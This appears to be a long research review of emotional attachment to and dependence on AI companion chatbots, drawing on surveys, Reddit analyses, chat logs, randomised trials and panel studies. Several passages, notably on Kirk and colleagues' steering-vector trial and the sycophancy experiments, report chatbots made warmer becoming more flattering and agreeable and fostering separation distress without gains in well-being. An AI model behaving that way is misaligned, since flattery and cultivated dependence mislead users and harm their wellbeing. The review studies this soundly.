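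The same editorial proposes measuring how badly someone copes when their relationship with a particular AI changes. It calls persistent difficulty "AI attachment dysregulation", which it presents as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. Two people might be equally fond of their chatbots, but one adapts to a replacement within a week while the other is still sleeping badly months later. To be useful, the concept should predict who will have lasting trouble better than measures of fondness or general dependence on AI do.

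### What attachment style predicts

Researchers study attachment *style* to learn which people are drawn to chatbots. Dolan's PsyPost article *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* covers a survey that measured attachment anxiety, emotional bond with AI, the tendency to see AI as humanlike (with items such as "I think AI is alive") and problematic use, including failed attempts to cut back. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use. Dolan writes that part of this link was direct and part went along with a stronger bond, particularly among people who saw AI as humanlike.

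This agrees with the older research on television characters and gadgets, in which attachment anxiety was often a better predictor than loneliness. But anxious people may worry more about their own habits and so report more problems for the same amount of use, which a questionnaire completed once can't rule out.

Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that the link between loneliness and intimacy with the companion depended on users' attachment insecurity and age, so two equally lonely people may respond quite differently to the same app.

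Avoidant people may use chatbots for another reason. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou analysed interviews with seven students who regularly used ChatGPT and were in romantic relationships. Those who described themselves as secure used it to sort out their thoughts before or alongside talking to other people. Avoidant students used it to keep some distance, and one said it might be "a crutch" that spared them from being vulnerable with another person. This resembles the finding that avoidant toddlers lasted longer in the playroom when they had their blanket. But the sample was tiny, the students chose their own attachment styles after a short explanation, and none chose the anxious style.

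People who use companion chatbots more often also tend to be more attached to them. In a survey of long-term users in mainland China, *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* found a standardised coefficient of 0.438 between frequency of use and attachment. This means, roughly, that users one standard deviation above average in frequency were 0.44 standard deviations above average in attachment. Frequent use could build attachment, but people who are already attached also have more reason to open the app.

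*Human 2.0?* describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Overreliance was associated with loneliness and fear of social judgement, but also with the well-being users felt they gained from the relationship. People who rely heavily on a companion may therefore be among those who praise it most, and their reliance would look like a success in a survey that measured only satisfaction.

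### Teenagers' accounts of overreliance

The most detailed first-person accounts come from Reddit. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "unhealthy", then used a language model and manual checks to find posts by people who appeared to be 13 to 17. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s.

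The teenagers most often gave emotional reasons for using the app. In 39 posts they described it as a way of coping, and in 24 they mentioned loneliness or isolation. Others started using it to write stories or pass the time. One teenager made a chatbot to serve as a father figure, and another turned to the app after a breakup. One spent 89 hours on it in a week.

The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction: conflict, salience (the activity dominates a person's life), withdrawal, tolerance (needing more of it), relapse and mood modification. The most common complaint was frustration at being unable to stop, which appeared in 60 posts (19%). In 43 posts teenagers described feeling attached to a character, and in 40 they said they put the app before everything else. Only 15 described a relapse, and five described needing more time or deeper engagement to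 stay satisfied. Teenagers may have had symptoms they didn't mention, so these figures are not rates of addiction, even among the people who posted.

The largest group of posts coded as withdrawal was 22 by teenagers upset about changes to the platform, some of whom had lost favourite characters. De Freitas counts such reactions as separation distress, a marker of attachment. A toddler who cries for a lost blanket is not in withdrawal the way a smoker who has quit is, so calling the teenagers' distress withdrawal assumes part of what a study of addiction would need to show.

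In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi used a much larger collection of quotations, from 3,930 posts in many Reddit communities. They used a language model to judge whether each post was probably written by a teenager, based on clues such as references to school. They placed 1,553 posts in a group about AI as an always available source of support and 1,730 in a group about guilt, stigma, schoolwork and loss of control, with some posts in both. These totals partly reflect how the researchers selected material, because their scoring system favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and they told the model to look for dependence and difficulty stopping when it picked out quotations.

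Romantic chatbots seem to have affected two users in this collection differently. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings, so the chatbot apparently worked somewhat like a secure base. The other felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although the user knew it wasn't real. In this case, the chatbot apparently held the user back.

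Accounts like these show that such things happen, what they feel like and sometimes in what order they happened. They can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss, such as guilt towards a machine, but they can't show how common those problems are. The 318 posts came from 291 accounts on the Character.AI forum, which had over 2.5 million members. Dividing accounts by members wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because most people who drift away from an app never announce it, while someone who can't stop has a reason to ask strangers for help. Some of the worst-affected teenagers may also have been too ashamed to post. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* covers another study with the same limits, based on 334 posts by people who thought they were addicted or worried that they might be.

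### Overreliance in donated conversations

People may also describe their own use inaccurately. Lin and Hou cite a study in which 92.9% of students' chat logs contained companionship-style behaviour, but only 11.8% of the students said they used AI for companionship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore examined what users wrote, analysing 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after removing histories that were purely fictional roleplay.

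Their taxonomy separates 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance from 35 kinds of relational harm. For example, asking the chatbot to decide whether an argument was the user's fault is a behaviour, while losing confidence in one's own judgement because of the chatbot is a harm. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversation histories, and at least one harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

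The 63.2% figure includes some ordinary behaviour. The two most common codes were sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion, which together made up 62% of all instances. Coders applied the companion code to a user who asked a chatbot for a story about its life as a spy. Signs closer to emotional dependence were much rarer. Users claimed an exclusive bond in five histories and said they didn't need to talk to others in five, and the coders found compulsive return in one. Five histories contained 61% of the messages marked for overreliance, so an average across all users would hide a few very intense relationships.

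Chat logs also have limits. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median history covered only about a tenth of a day, which is too short to show a lasting bond. Logs also leave out what users do offline, such as skipping dinner with a friend, unless they mention it. The categories overlap because "dependency" is coded as a harm and "emotional dependence" as a behaviour, so it is not surprising that the two codes often appeared together.

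The individual cases are more informative than the totals. One man told his Replika that he had discovered his wife's affair, and it asked him for his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening. Its failure to comfort him is a different problem from a chatbot comforting a user so well that he stops talking to anyone else.

Another user, P11, talked to a chatbot named Lexa about her family and her relationship. She told Lexa she would always love it, and the coders recorded dependency. She also wrote of growing self-hatred and said she couldn't afford a therapist. But Lexa had encouraged her to talk to other people about her problems, and she said doing so had helped. The researchers counted her history among the 12 with relational harm, although someone looking for evidence of a secure base might also have chosen it.

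## Randomised experiments with companion chatbots

P11, the woman who began talking to other people about her problems after Lexa encouraged her to, might have done so anyway. Her chat history isn't enough to tell whether Lexa made the difference. Researchers can test a chatbot's effect on groups of people by randomly assigning who talks to one, or which version they talk to. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so if one later does better, the chatbot is probably the reason.

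### Relief after a single conversation

People feel less lonely just after talking to a friendly chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes chatting to a chatbot called Jessie, chatting to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by about seven points both with Jessie (33.5 to 26.8) and with a person (38.4 to 31.3). YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became about five points lonelier.

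The researchers told another group that Jessie was human. Only 37% believed it, and their loneliness fell by ten points. The researchers analysed only these believers, who may have believed it because their conversations went especially well, so the result doesn't show that believing the partner is human helps.

The finding that Jessie did as well as a person comes from comparing 54 people who talked to Jessie with 46 who talked to a stranger from a website for paid online tasks. The researchers excluded about half of those recruited for failing a comprehension question that seems to have been confusing, though the results were similar with them included. The study also compared Jessie only with a quarter-hour conversation with a stranger, which is a low standard for human company.

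People who are asked about loneliness both before and after a chat may guess the answer the researchers hope for, so in a later experiment De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among people given a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Irritation with the limited chatbot can't explain much of this gap, because that chatbot left loneliness unchanged in an experiment that measured it both before and after the chat.

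That experiment, with 1,381 people, examined why Jessie helped. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the researchers instructed one to be a caring companion, one to be a formal assistant and one to do only the three dull tasks. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. People also rated how "heard" they felt, meaning how much the chatbot seemed to understand them and pay attention. The companion scored 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25.

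In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as its perceived competence. This is weaker evidence than the difference between the chatbots, because researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot but not to feeling heard. Participants gave both ratings after the chat, so someone who had cheered up for another reason might have rated Jessie's listening more highly.

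In a one-week experiment, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. Jessie now remembered earlier conversations. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during the daily chats. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same on each of the other six.

But the relief did not build up over the week. Before their chats, people were on average roughly as lonely as the comparison group, whose scores fell from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness declined in both groups, and at least as fast among people who never talked to Jessie. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas therefore describes the relief as acute, not durable.

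The timing also suggests that the relief didn't depend on a bond, so in this respect Jessie worked more like the pacifier than the blanket. Jessie helped most on the first day, when it was new to everyone, and did not become more comforting as people got to know it.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

A trial with a longer-term measure of loneliness had a less favourable result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomised 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. At the end, only those who had texted a person were less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking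 to Sam than after writing.

The two sets of results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt within minutes of a chat, while Li's team compared loneliness before the study with loneliness on day 15. Li told 404 Media that people feel better when researchers ask them immediately after an interaction. A student could feel better after chatting with Sam every evening and still be just as lonely two weeks later.

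Feeling heard doesn't seem to explain why the fellow student helped more, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suggests that caring for someone else may explain the difference. Designers could try to reproduce this with a chatbot that asks for support, but it would be simulating the kind of need that can make a user feel guilty about leaving.

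There are other explanations. De Freitas points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the human partners had met briefly in person beforehand and that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. A fellow student may also introduce someone to more friends or be someone to sit with in a lecture. Students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study, so some of the benefit may have come from a new friendship.

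Dunn cautions that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. Existing trials with older people are too small to test this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three of them, with 190 participants. On average, loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower with a chatbot or robot, which would be a substantial benefit. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher, so the evidence is compatible with anything from a very large reduction in loneliness to a large increase.

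A trial with a commercial companion app also found no overall effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes feeling that one belongs in a community. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

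Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who began with a stronger wish for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with other people. The researchers propose that the wish for company leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, which in turn increases its influence on their lives.

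Their main measure of influence did not distinguish help from harm. Participants rated Replika's effect on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the researchers counted how far each answer was from the neutral score of 4. Someone who answered 6 because Replika had helped them get on with their sister scored the same as someone who answered 2 because it had come between them. The researchers also did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed. Some of the pattern might have come from people who choose strong answers on every questionnaire.

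### Heavier use in the four-week ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, such as personal or impersonal. None of these assignments had a significant effect on the psychosocial outcomes.

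Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, such as greater loneliness. But they chose how long to chat beyond the required minimum, so the experiment does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes. Suppose two men are randomly assigned to voice conversations. One man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour a day, while the other man does only the required few minutes. The first man will probably be lonelier at the end, but his loneliness may have caused the extra use rather than resulted from it.

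To measure the effects of heavier use, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use as well. The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than using no AI, because every participant used it. Surveys that follow people for a year can help establish whether loneliness or heavy use comes first, though they involve no random assignment.

### How a steering vector sets a chatbot's warmth

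Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship, which is closer to the design of a companion. They did this with the steering vector described in the opening section, using a multiplier that could range from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. This changes what the later layers compute, and so what the model is likely to write.

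Kirk and colleagues first used language models to generate thousands of situations, each with two possible replies. If a user had a bad day, the relationship-seeking reply might mention the chatbot's "own" bad day, while the relationship-avoiding reply might list three ways to relax. Another model removed the poorer examples, and the researchers split longer conversations into several examples each, which gave them 15,896 pairs for training.

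They then searched for a single vector *v* that would make the warm replies more probable and the cold ones less probable. For each pair, the training tried to increase a score:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{P_v(\text{warm})}{P_0(\text{warm})}-\log\frac{P_v(\text{cold})}{P_0(\text{cold})}\right]$$

Here *P*₀ is the probability that the ordinary model would write a reply, and *P*ᵥ is the probability after the researchers add *v*. The constant β controls how far the steered model can differ from the original. If adding *v* makes the warm reply twice as likely and the cold reply half as likely, the expression in brackets is log 4. If *v* changes nothing, it is zero. The researchers left the model itself unchanged throughout training. At random points, they subtracted *v* and reversed the goal, so that subtracting the same vector would make replies colder.

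They trained 32 such vectors, using two sizes of Llama and several layers, and kept one for layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model because it had a strong effect without making the text less coherent. During a conversation, the software added λ × *v* to the activations at that layer, where λ is the multiplier. A setting of +0.5 added half the vector, and −1 subtracted the whole vector. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the multiplier rose.

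Written instructions would have been simpler than steering but less reliable. The researchers simulated users who asked the model to change style halfway through a conversation, for example by saying "talk to me like we're close friends". Models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, so participants in the real trial couldn't easily make a cold chatbot warm by asking it to change.

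The vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In tests, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of multipliers, but people with a warmer chatbot still had a more sycophantic one. The trial therefore can't show how people would respond to a chatbot that was warm and also willing to tell them they were wrong.

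### How much warmth people liked

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one of the assigned conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five multipliers (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal topics or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot could access earlier conversations. About nine in ten stayed until the end.

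The relationship-seeking versions (those with positive multipliers) joked and professed an interest in the user. Averaged over the month, people found them 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful.

As the multiplier made the chatbot warmer, people's enjoyment rose, peaked near +0.5 and then fell. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because they disliked extravagant emotion or claims of lived experience from a machine. The location of the peak is approximate because the researchers tested no values between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1.

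The typical commercial model, at 0.28 in 2025, was already close to this peak. In a similar test of relationship-seeking, raising the multiplier by one unit added about 2.4 points, so moving from 0.28 to +0.5 would add roughly half a point. If scores had kept rising by a point a year, the typical model would have reached +0.5 roughly half a year later.

The advantage of the warm versions shrank over time. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging.

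At first, people liked the chatbot more when they had emotional conversations about personal matters than when they debated policy, but this advantage also declined over the month. They came to find the emotional conversations less helpful as well.

Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats, but surprisingly, this didn't affect how much they liked it. Even without memory, the warm versions gave people a stronger impression of being remembered than the cold versions did. Memory may still matter in a long relationship. Ruth had spent a year telling Wren about her life, whereas these participants had talked with a chatbot for a few hours at most.

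### Sadness when the conversations ended

People became sadder to part with the warm chatbots even as those chatbots lost some of their appeal. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers used this rating to measure separation distress and also to represent wanting. Distress was six points higher with the warm versions and rose in every group, by an average of about two points a week. It rose faster with the warm versions, and again it peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

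Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. One would expect this if they were attached to it, but they were also finishing a paid study that nearly everyone enjoyed, and a single question can't fully separate the two losses. The higher distress in the warm groups is better evidence that the chatbot had an effect, since the study ended for everyone.

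In a good friendship, excitement may also fade while attachment grows, because the two people come to know each other better. Kirk and colleagues found that people instead felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, even as they grew sadder at parting from it. People felt more understood by the warm versions overall, but this feeling declined faster with greater warmth.

The warm versions also increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by about six points on a 100-point scale, though people may not act on such intentions. The trial couldn't show whether people would have used a warm chatbot more often, because it fixed the schedule of conversations. An app that let people use it whenever they liked would measure wanting more directly.

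The researchers did include one test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either finish immediately or say goodbye to the chatbot first. Participants earned a fixed amount, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Still, 44% chose to do so, and their average separation distress was 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who finished immediately.

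Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. To estimate how many would do so after a brief acquaintance, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had only one session with a chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in the month-long trial, which implies a rate of about 28% after one session (doubling the odds does not double the percentage). The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the extra goodbyes may partly reflect differences between the participants. For instance, those who finished a month of daily chats may have been unusually conscientious.

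Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but the warm versions as a whole did not produce significantly more of them than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those people felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. A goodbye can evidently mean several things, perhaps including a last attempt to get a friendly reply from a formal chatbot.

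### Wanting more while liking less

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four profiles. They estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot rose or fell over the month, and whether their wanting, as measured by separation distress, rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
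| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. This profile alone doesn't show emotional dependence. Someone whose liking fell slightly and who felt slightly sadder on the last Friday would fit it, even if they never thought about the chatbot again.

Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants, and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of participants would have shown both (0.682 × 0.411). The actual figure was lower, at 23.0%, because liking and wanting tended to move together. It therefore does not show that the two diverged more often than expected by chance.

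The stronger evidence is that the lottery affected who ended up with this profile. Kirk and colleagues expressed the effect as a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. It is calculated as follows:

$$\text{Number needed to harm}=\frac{1}{\text{risk with exposure}-\text{risk without it}}$$

The number needed to harm was 23 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones, which means one extra case for every 23 people, or about 43 per 1,000. Based on the other figures in the paper, this is a rise from roughly 21% of people to 25%. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones.

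Companion apps usually combine warmth with personal conversation. When the researchers compared people who had both with people who debated politics with a cold chatbot, the number of people per extra case fell to 11. The rate was roughly 27% in the first group and 18% in the second, a difference of about 91 cases per 1,000 people.

The first estimate is quite uncertain: a conventional 95% interval would run from almost no extra cases to nearly 90 per 1,000. The interval for the combined comparison would be about 30 to 150 per 1,000, which is stronger evidence that warmth and personal conversation together have some effect. Both estimates compare people who used different kinds of AI, so they don't show how many cases would disappear if nobody used AI.

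They also describe people from the general population who talked for a few minutes a day on a schedule. A lonely or anxious person who sought out a companion might respond more strongly, or might gain something that the average participant didn't need. Applying the figure of 91 per 1,000 to a companion app's customers would therefore be a guess.

### Four weeks without a gain in well-being

A person might reasonably accept some sadness at parting if the relationship had done them good. Kirk and colleagues looked for this benefit using established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. They combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

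After four weeks, the warm and cold versions had produced almost identical results. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). In social health, it was 0.04 in favour of the warm versions (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. Warmth improved people's mood immediately after conversations, but this benefit shrank with repetition.

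People who discussed their emotions every day, choosing from topics such as health and relationships, finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated with a chatbot arguing for government policies. The difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, and it need not mean that the emotional conversations did harm.

By the end of the month, people who had debated policy were in better emotional health than people in the single-session trial, while those who had discussed their emotions were about the same. The political conversations may therefore have helped, perhaps because they were stimulating or distracted people from their troubles. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took time people could have spent on something more helpful, rather than harming them directly. This comparison is also between groups from separate trials, so the explanation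 is tentative.

The warm versions had a larger effect on what people believed about AI. They moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend, though on average people still placed it nearer to a tool. They also made AI seem 11 points more conscious and added five points to people's belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings. This last increase didn't appear after a single session. Guingrich and Graziano could only observe that some people saw Replika as more humanlike than others did, whereas this trial shows that a developer can make people see a chatbot as more humanlike by changing its design.

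The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, a much smaller model than the leading ones of 2025, because the researchers needed access to a model's internal activations. A more capable companion might improve well-being more by giving better advice or noticing more of what a user needs. It might also stay appealing for longer. The trial can't show whether either would happen, but it does show that making the same model warmer improved the experience without improving people's well-being over a month.

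### Why first impressions mislead developers

These results show a problem with a common way of training chatbots. Developers usually ask people which of two replies they prefer, or how they rate a brief conversation, and then train the model to produce more of what people liked. Kirk and colleagues argue that this favours behaviour that makes a good first impression, even if its appeal doesn't last.

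If a company tested a warm and a cold version of a chatbot on people who had never used either, the trial's figures suggest it would find the warm version 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage would be only four points. If the company relied on the first test, it would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth by a factor of nearly three, and might sacrifice too much accuracy or frankness to make the chatbot warm.

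Running the test for longer would not solve the whole problem. The warm version was still ahead after a month, so a company that cared only about engagement would still choose it. The company would also have found that moderate warmth kept users most attached, which it might welcome. The researchers in the month-long trial could detect the lack of any benefit because they also measured well-being.

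The argument may explain why models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, but the trial didn't test that. Companies could have made their models warmer deliberately, for instance because a friendly product sells better. The effect on users would be similar in both cases.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar gap between immediate pleasure and later benefit. It covers five experiments with 3,075 people, including one experiment that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. Sycophantic AI consistently made people feel good in the moment, but it didn't increase their intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives. By the end of the three weeks, participants were almost as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family.

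One remedy is to let users choose a chatbot's manner. Kirk and colleagues see some promise in this, since people can learn to like a more businesslike model. But in the research on sycophancy, most people who were offered a choice picked the sycophantic version over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, rather than because its advice was better. Letting users choose can therefore reproduce the bias towards immediate appeal, particularly if they choose before they have spent time with any of the options.

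### Two weeks without AI

The four-week trials do not show what people would have done without AI. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied this by randomly assigning 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. Their general mood, wider well-being and time spent working didn't change significantly.

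Very few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. ChatGPT seems to have reduced contact with other people mainly by making it less necessary. In the two-week group, some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues, and about one in 13 explicitly mentioned going to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI.

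The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. Someone who used to ring a brother about every problem with the car may need time to start ringing him again after the website is blocked.

The experiment has weaknesses that could have exaggerated the benefit. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with about $6 for one day. They may have felt they should report an improvement, or made a special effort to see friends. A quarter of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the end of the main study. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but no adjustment can fully replace them.

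If the result is right, a chatbot can displace human company without being warm or forming a bond with anyone. That would fit with Kirk and colleagues finding no difference in social health between users of their warm and cold versions, since both versions took up the same few minutes a day.

These adults saw more people after losing access to their chatbots, which is also the reverse of what happened in the playroom, where toddlers attached to a blanket explored more when they had it with them. But most of the adults had used their chatbots as a convenient source of answers, not as a companion they depended on for comfort. Someone who talks to Replika every night might phone a friend on the first evening without it, or might spend that evening alone and miserable.

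## Long-term surveys and chat records

None of these trials lasted much longer than a month, though a bond with a companion chatbot can last for years. To cover longer periods, researchers survey the same people repeatedly (a panel study) or analyse records of past conversations. People in these studies choose how much to use a chatbot, which makes it much harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

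### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The sample was 2,149 people, half of them British (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported doing so in each survey.

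A two-way analysis tests whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

$$L_{t+1}=a\,L_t+b\,C_t+\text{error}$$

$$C_{t+1}=c\,C_t+d\,L_t+\text{error}$$

Here *L* is loneliness, *C* is chatbot use and *t* is the survey number. If *b* is positive, then among people equally lonely in January, those who used a chatbot more that month tended to be lonelier in May. If *d* is positive, then among people who used a chatbot equally in January, the lonelier ones tended to use it more in May.

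Folk and Dunn asked people a single question about how emotionally isolated they felt. Feeling more isolated predicted more chatbot use later, and more chatbot use predicted feeling more isolated later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

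Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a chatbot would not easily shift it. Measurement error is another possible explanation, because a single question measures loneliness imprecisely. Suppose a woman is lonelier in January than her answer suggests, and talks to a chatbot a lot because she is lonely. If she answers more accurately in May, the analysis would show heavy use followed by rising isolation, although nothing about her has changed. A longer, more reliable questionnaire would reduce this error, and the broader measure showed no effect of chatbot use.

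Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction with a method fixed in advance. Trying several measures and directions makes it more likely that researchers will find a link by chance, so someone needs to repeat the test on new people. Folk also avoids calling the result a "spiral", since something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

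The surveys covered moving home, a breakup, a new steady relationship and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that none of these events led to more chatbot use four months later, though people felt less connected after a breakup.

### A night worker who starts using a companion

Martin, a hypothetical warehouse worker, rates his loneliness at 4 out of 10 in a January survey. In February his employer moves him to night shifts. He misses his weekly football game and is wide awake at 3 a.m. on his days off, so in March he starts talking to a companion chatbot. He rates his loneliness at 6 in May and 8 in September, by which time his friends have stopped inviting him to things.

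Some of Martin's loneliness came before he used the chatbot and led him to it, an example of *reverse causation*. A researcher who surveyed him only in May would find that he was lonely and talked to a chatbot every night, and might blame the chatbot for his loneliness. A panel study can guard against this mistake because it also includes his answer from January.

The analysis can still be wrong about the change between May and September. Martin used the chatbot heavily in May and grew lonelier afterwards, so he would count as evidence that chatbots increase loneliness. But his night shifts, which were not on the list of life events, caused both the heavy use and the increased loneliness. The chatbot may even have helped, if he would have reached 9 without it. Nobody can observe how lonely Martin would have been in September without the chatbot, which is why experiments use a comparison group.

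*Selection* affects who is in the study. Martin's colleague Priya tried the same app in March, thought it was silly and deleted it. Another colleague used it for two months, felt braver and joined a climbing club. A survey of current users would include Martin but miss the other two, and so overstate how lonely people are after trying the app.

*Dropout* can bias the results in either direction. Suppose 100 people like Martin begin with an average loneliness of 7. A year later, half of them are at 4 and half at 8, so the true average has fallen to 6. If 30 of those who recovered are too busy to answer the last survey, the average among the other 70 is 6.9, and the improvement almost disappears. If 30 of the lonely ones are too miserable to answer, the average is 5.1, and the improvement looks nearly twice as large as it was.

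In Folk and Dunn's study, 979 people (46%) completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. Statistical methods can use incomplete records, but they generally assume that people's earlier answers explain who left. That assumption would fail if people stopped answering because of something that happened after their last survey.

Changes across a whole population are even harder to attribute to chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science describes a reanalysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which daily speech fell by an average of 338 words a year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

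### A semester at four Chinese colleges

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) followed 1,200 students in Jiangxi and Guangdong through three surveys about eight weeks apart. All had recently used a chatbot such as DeepSeek or Doubao. The surveys measured how supported students felt by the chatbot rather than how much they used it, with statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for".

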